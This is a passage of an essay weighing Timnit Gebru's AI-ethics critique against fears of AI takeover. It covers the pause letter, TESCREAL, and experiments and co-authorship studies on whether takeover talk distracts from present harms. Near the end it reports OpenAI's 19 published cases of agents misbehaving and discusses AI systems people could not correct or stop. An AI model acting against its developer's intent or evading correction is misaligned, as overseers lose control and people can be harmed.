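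Her time at Google had given her reasons to think so. In a talk at Stanford in May 2022, Gebru recalled hiring a colleague from Morocco two weeks before she left the company. He told people at Google that the Moroccan government used social media to harass citizens and journalists, and that friends of his had gone to prison, but nothing changed. She concluded that ethical work will not happen if institutions don't allow it.

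In her 2026 interview with Scientific American, Gebru called the field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said researchers neglect basics such as proper documentation. She would change the funding first, so that scientific curiosity and people's wellbeing drive research rather than corporations or the military. She also advises young scientists to "question incentive structures". She does not mention the make-up of the workforce.

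A diverse laboratory under the same incentives would probably notice more problems, as Raji did, and fix those that were cheap to fix or embarrassing to leave alone. The experience of Raji, the Moroccan colleague and Gebru suggests that it would be much less likely to give up something profitable. But each of them was one employee, or one of a few, in a company that other people ran. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when people from excluded groups control the budget of a large AI company.

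Gebru's favourite example in the 2026 interview is Te Hiku Media, a small organisation in New Zealand that builds tools for reviving languages and runs them on its own computers. Its builders chose a different problem from the one Google or OpenAI would have chosen, but they also had a different purpose and far less money. It is therefore unclear from this example how much of the difference comes from who they are and how much from what they are paid to do.

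## How did the remark come to set AI ethics against fear of takeover?

People who quote the 2016 post today may want it to support one of three separate claims. The mildest is that Gebru herself was worried about groupthink and exclusion, not about machines taking over. A stronger claim is that a takeover is too unlikely to worry about. The third is that talk of takeover draws attention away from present harms. Someone could, for example, think a takeover quite likely and still work on discrimination because too few others do, and a person who considers a takeover a fantasy could also think that talking about it does no damage.

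In the post, Gebru stated only her priorities. She argued for the other two claims later, mostly in reply to people with a lot of money or a large audience.

### Effective altruism and the pause letter

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and careers will do the most good, and some of its largest donors have paid for research on takeover risk. In a 2022 essay for Wired, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, Gebru argued that the movement's influence on AI research was helping to create a race to build harmful systems. This goes further than the distraction claim, because it implies that the safety movement is partly responsible for the danger. The argument has some merit, since OpenAI, whose promise of safe AI had angered her in 2015, was soon one of the leaders of the race.

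Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cite the essay for the claim that focusing on unlikely but enormous risks is a distraction. In their summary, this focus uses up talent, funding and attention that could go to harms already falling on marginalised people, whose claims have to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative dangers.

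In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" about "imagined" powerful digital minds overshadowed them, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and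 exploitative labour practices.

The reply makes the distraction claim openly, and the word "imagined" partly implies that takeover is unlikely. The reply was a little unfair to the letter, which also warned of propaganda and lost jobs and asked for independent audits and more regulation. But the four had reason to be annoyed that the institute had used their paper to support priorities they did not share. In the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter presented a narrative that "benefits the supporters" of the institute, whose major donors included Elon Musk's foundation.

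### Hinton's answer

In May 2023, after Hinton had gone public with his fears, Mitchell complained that he was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off", according to Fortune (2023). CNN's Jake Tapper asked Hinton about his silence when Google dismissed Gebru. He replied that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

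The answer sounds dismissive, and it did a lot to turn a difference of emphasis into a contest between two camps. He gave Rolling Stone a fuller answer, which is reprinted in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). He still thought the replacement of humans as the "apex intelligence" was the more serious threat, but said bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". He also said he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had kept quiet about her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

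Hinton ranked dangers by how bad they could get, while Mitchell gave more weight to harms that are certain and already under way. Both rankings are defensible, and the choice between them depends on how likely a takeover is, how soon it could come and whether work on one problem takes away from work on the other.

In the same article Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an AI ethics team at Twitter, says people like Hinton are mostly wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality, so their biggest fears are about other things. This is Gebru's 2016 argument about narrow groups, applied to fear of takeover. It may well explain why someone overlooks discrimination, but it is a much weaker reason to think the fear is mistaken, since a sheltered person can still be right about a danger.

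### TESCREAL

The reply to the pause letter also attacked the ideas behind it. A passage quoted in *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) calls the Future of Life Institute "longtermist" and links it to a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, because so many people may live then.

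Gebru developed this objection with Torres, and in 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists these as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. In their First Monday paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the push for AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

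In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything" about the race to build AI. It covers people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, thought the pause letter did not go far enough and wanted labs to stop indefinitely, while others under the same label are building AGI as fast as they can. A shared intellectual ancestry can't explain both positions very well, and it doesn't settle whether AI could escape control.

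Gebru and Torres are closer to their opponents on what to do about AI than the acronym TESCREAL suggests. Their paper ends with the advice Gebru gave in her Stanford lecture, to work on defined tasks instead of AGI. Many people who fear a takeover would be glad if the labs followed that advice.

### Her case in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Gebru was making all three claims together. In Wired in September, she made a comparison with a bridge collapse, which people blame on the builders. The comparison is a good answer to any company that talks about its AI as if the AI were responsible for its own behavior. She had made a similar point about responsibility to The Guardian and The Markup.

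But the bridge comparison is about who is responsible, and it doesn't show that the bridge will stand. Engineers who worry about a collapse usually want someone to be liable for it too. Liability also works best when a court and a solvent company survive the disaster, so it doesn't help with the worst outcomes Hinton has in mind.

On 29 September President Trump and leading technology executives signed voluntary safety standards for AI at the White House. Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award, appeared on the news programme Democracy Now! two days later. In Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), she says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is shaping rules to suit itself. She accuses Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent"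 when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". In her view, they are lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

Some history supports the charge. Altman and Amodei both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Rolling Stone India's article cites a report in TIME that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law, and describes a voluntary agreement that summer between companies and President Biden, with no means of enforcement. The 2026 standards were also voluntary. This is fair evidence that companies prefer rules they find acceptable. It is weaker evidence that they talk about extinction to get such rules, because companies that never mention extinction also lobby against regulation. If the problem is self-regulation, the remedy is binding law, which is compatible with taking takeover seriously.

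She explained the marketing argument at more length in November, in Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Nerd Reich. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried so much about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Gebru thinks such warnings contain a coded message that utopia will come if "the good guys" control the machine god, and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connects the latest warnings to defence contracts and to the expected stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

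She then says that the companies are now using the same rhetoric as an excuse not to list. Her explanation is hard to test because it fits whether or not a company lists. Her own anecdote also fits it poorly, since Musk was warning about AI in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. Self-interest probably influences which warnings companies publicise, and when. But a person can sincerely hold a fear that is also good marketing, and Duran suggests as much in the conversation when he says that these people already had an apocalyptic mindset.

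Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, doesn't fit the distraction claim well. He says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, the kind of issue AI ethics usually takes up, and he still ranks extinction risk higher. His fear of extinction evidently did not stop him from acting on a more immediate problem, though one person's case can't show what happens across a field.

### Does talk of takeover distract people?

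The distraction claim has spread well beyond Gebru. In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* mainly criticizes that editorial.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can mean several things, though. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break it into steps and question each one. In one version, the talk feeds hype and investment, which then crowd out concern for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, someone would still have to show that the money took attention from present harms. They are more sympathetic to another version,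 in which executives who resist regulation and advocate self-regulation could certainly distract from current problems.

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the best experimental test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

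The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim were right about individuals, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The changes compared with the control group were as follows.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1, 3,000 people | Study 2, 3,000 people | Study 3, 4,800 people |
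|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is clearly statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the claim but narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and there was no such fall in the larger third study. Regardless of what they had read, participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

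This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. However, people can raise one rating without lowering another, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments measured what people thought just after reading, so they can't show the effect of years of coverage. They also can't show where foundations put their grants, which experts ministers invite, or which clauses survive in a law, and Gebru's complaint was largely about such decisions.

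Some readers have treated the matter as closed. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, also treats funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

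Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised people for long, and that public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, campaigners who fear a takeover have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller studied researchers rather than the public. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 100,000 presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written papers with whom. About 83% of collaborations were within one of the two fields.

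Some of Roytburg and Miller's other figures suggest the separation is less complete. They stress in their abstract that the two fields depend on a few well-connected people, and the top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. Also, 51% of the authors with at least two papers in the sample had used vocabulary from both fields.

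Paper counts give the distraction claim little support. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences. But the balance depends on which conferences they chose, and two of the twelve specialise in ethics. Their "safety" category also includes work on making systems robust, much of which has nothing to do with takeover. Paper counts also don't measure funding, and safety research inside companies often never reaches a conference.

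They see the same split in policy. They write that landmark international reports on AI safety concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers fairness but does not address long-term catastrophe. This is closer to Gebru's complaint than any survey, though each side neglects the other's concerns.

### Is takeover worth worrying about in 2026?

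Gebru offers less argument for the claim that takeover is unlikely. On The Nerd Reich, she said that when she tells reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist", they ask how she knows, and she replies that she is not the person they should be asking. Her reply is reasonable, because people who make an extraordinary claim should have to support it. But AI systems could take over without being godlike if they were capable enough, in enough important places, that people could not correct or stop them.

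Her phrase "faulty, unreliable systems" only partly describes AI's capabilities by late 2026. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settled two other central conjectures in the same area. A system that does this is not just repeating its training data. Yet in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and found that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The models can outdo specialists on a problem with a checkable answer and still fall short on ordinary work.

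That unevenness is only partly reassuring. A takeover would probably require long, messy work in the real world, where the models are weakest. But people tend to give a system more access after it does something brilliant, and an unreliable system with a lot of access can do damage without any plan to take power.

As for control, Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Outsiders can't tell from this number how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and the total number of tasks is unknown. The cases show that a leading developer can't always make its agents do what it intends, but not that any agent wanted power or that people were unable to stop one.

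Both camps can cite these incidents as evidence. To Gebru, they are product faults, and OpenAI should be responsible for them as a builder is for a bridge. To someone worried about takeover, they are early, still correctable examples of a problem that could get much worse as the systems improve. Both descriptions can be true, but the camps disagree about whether methods of control will improve as fast as the systems do, and 19 cases from one company can't settle that.
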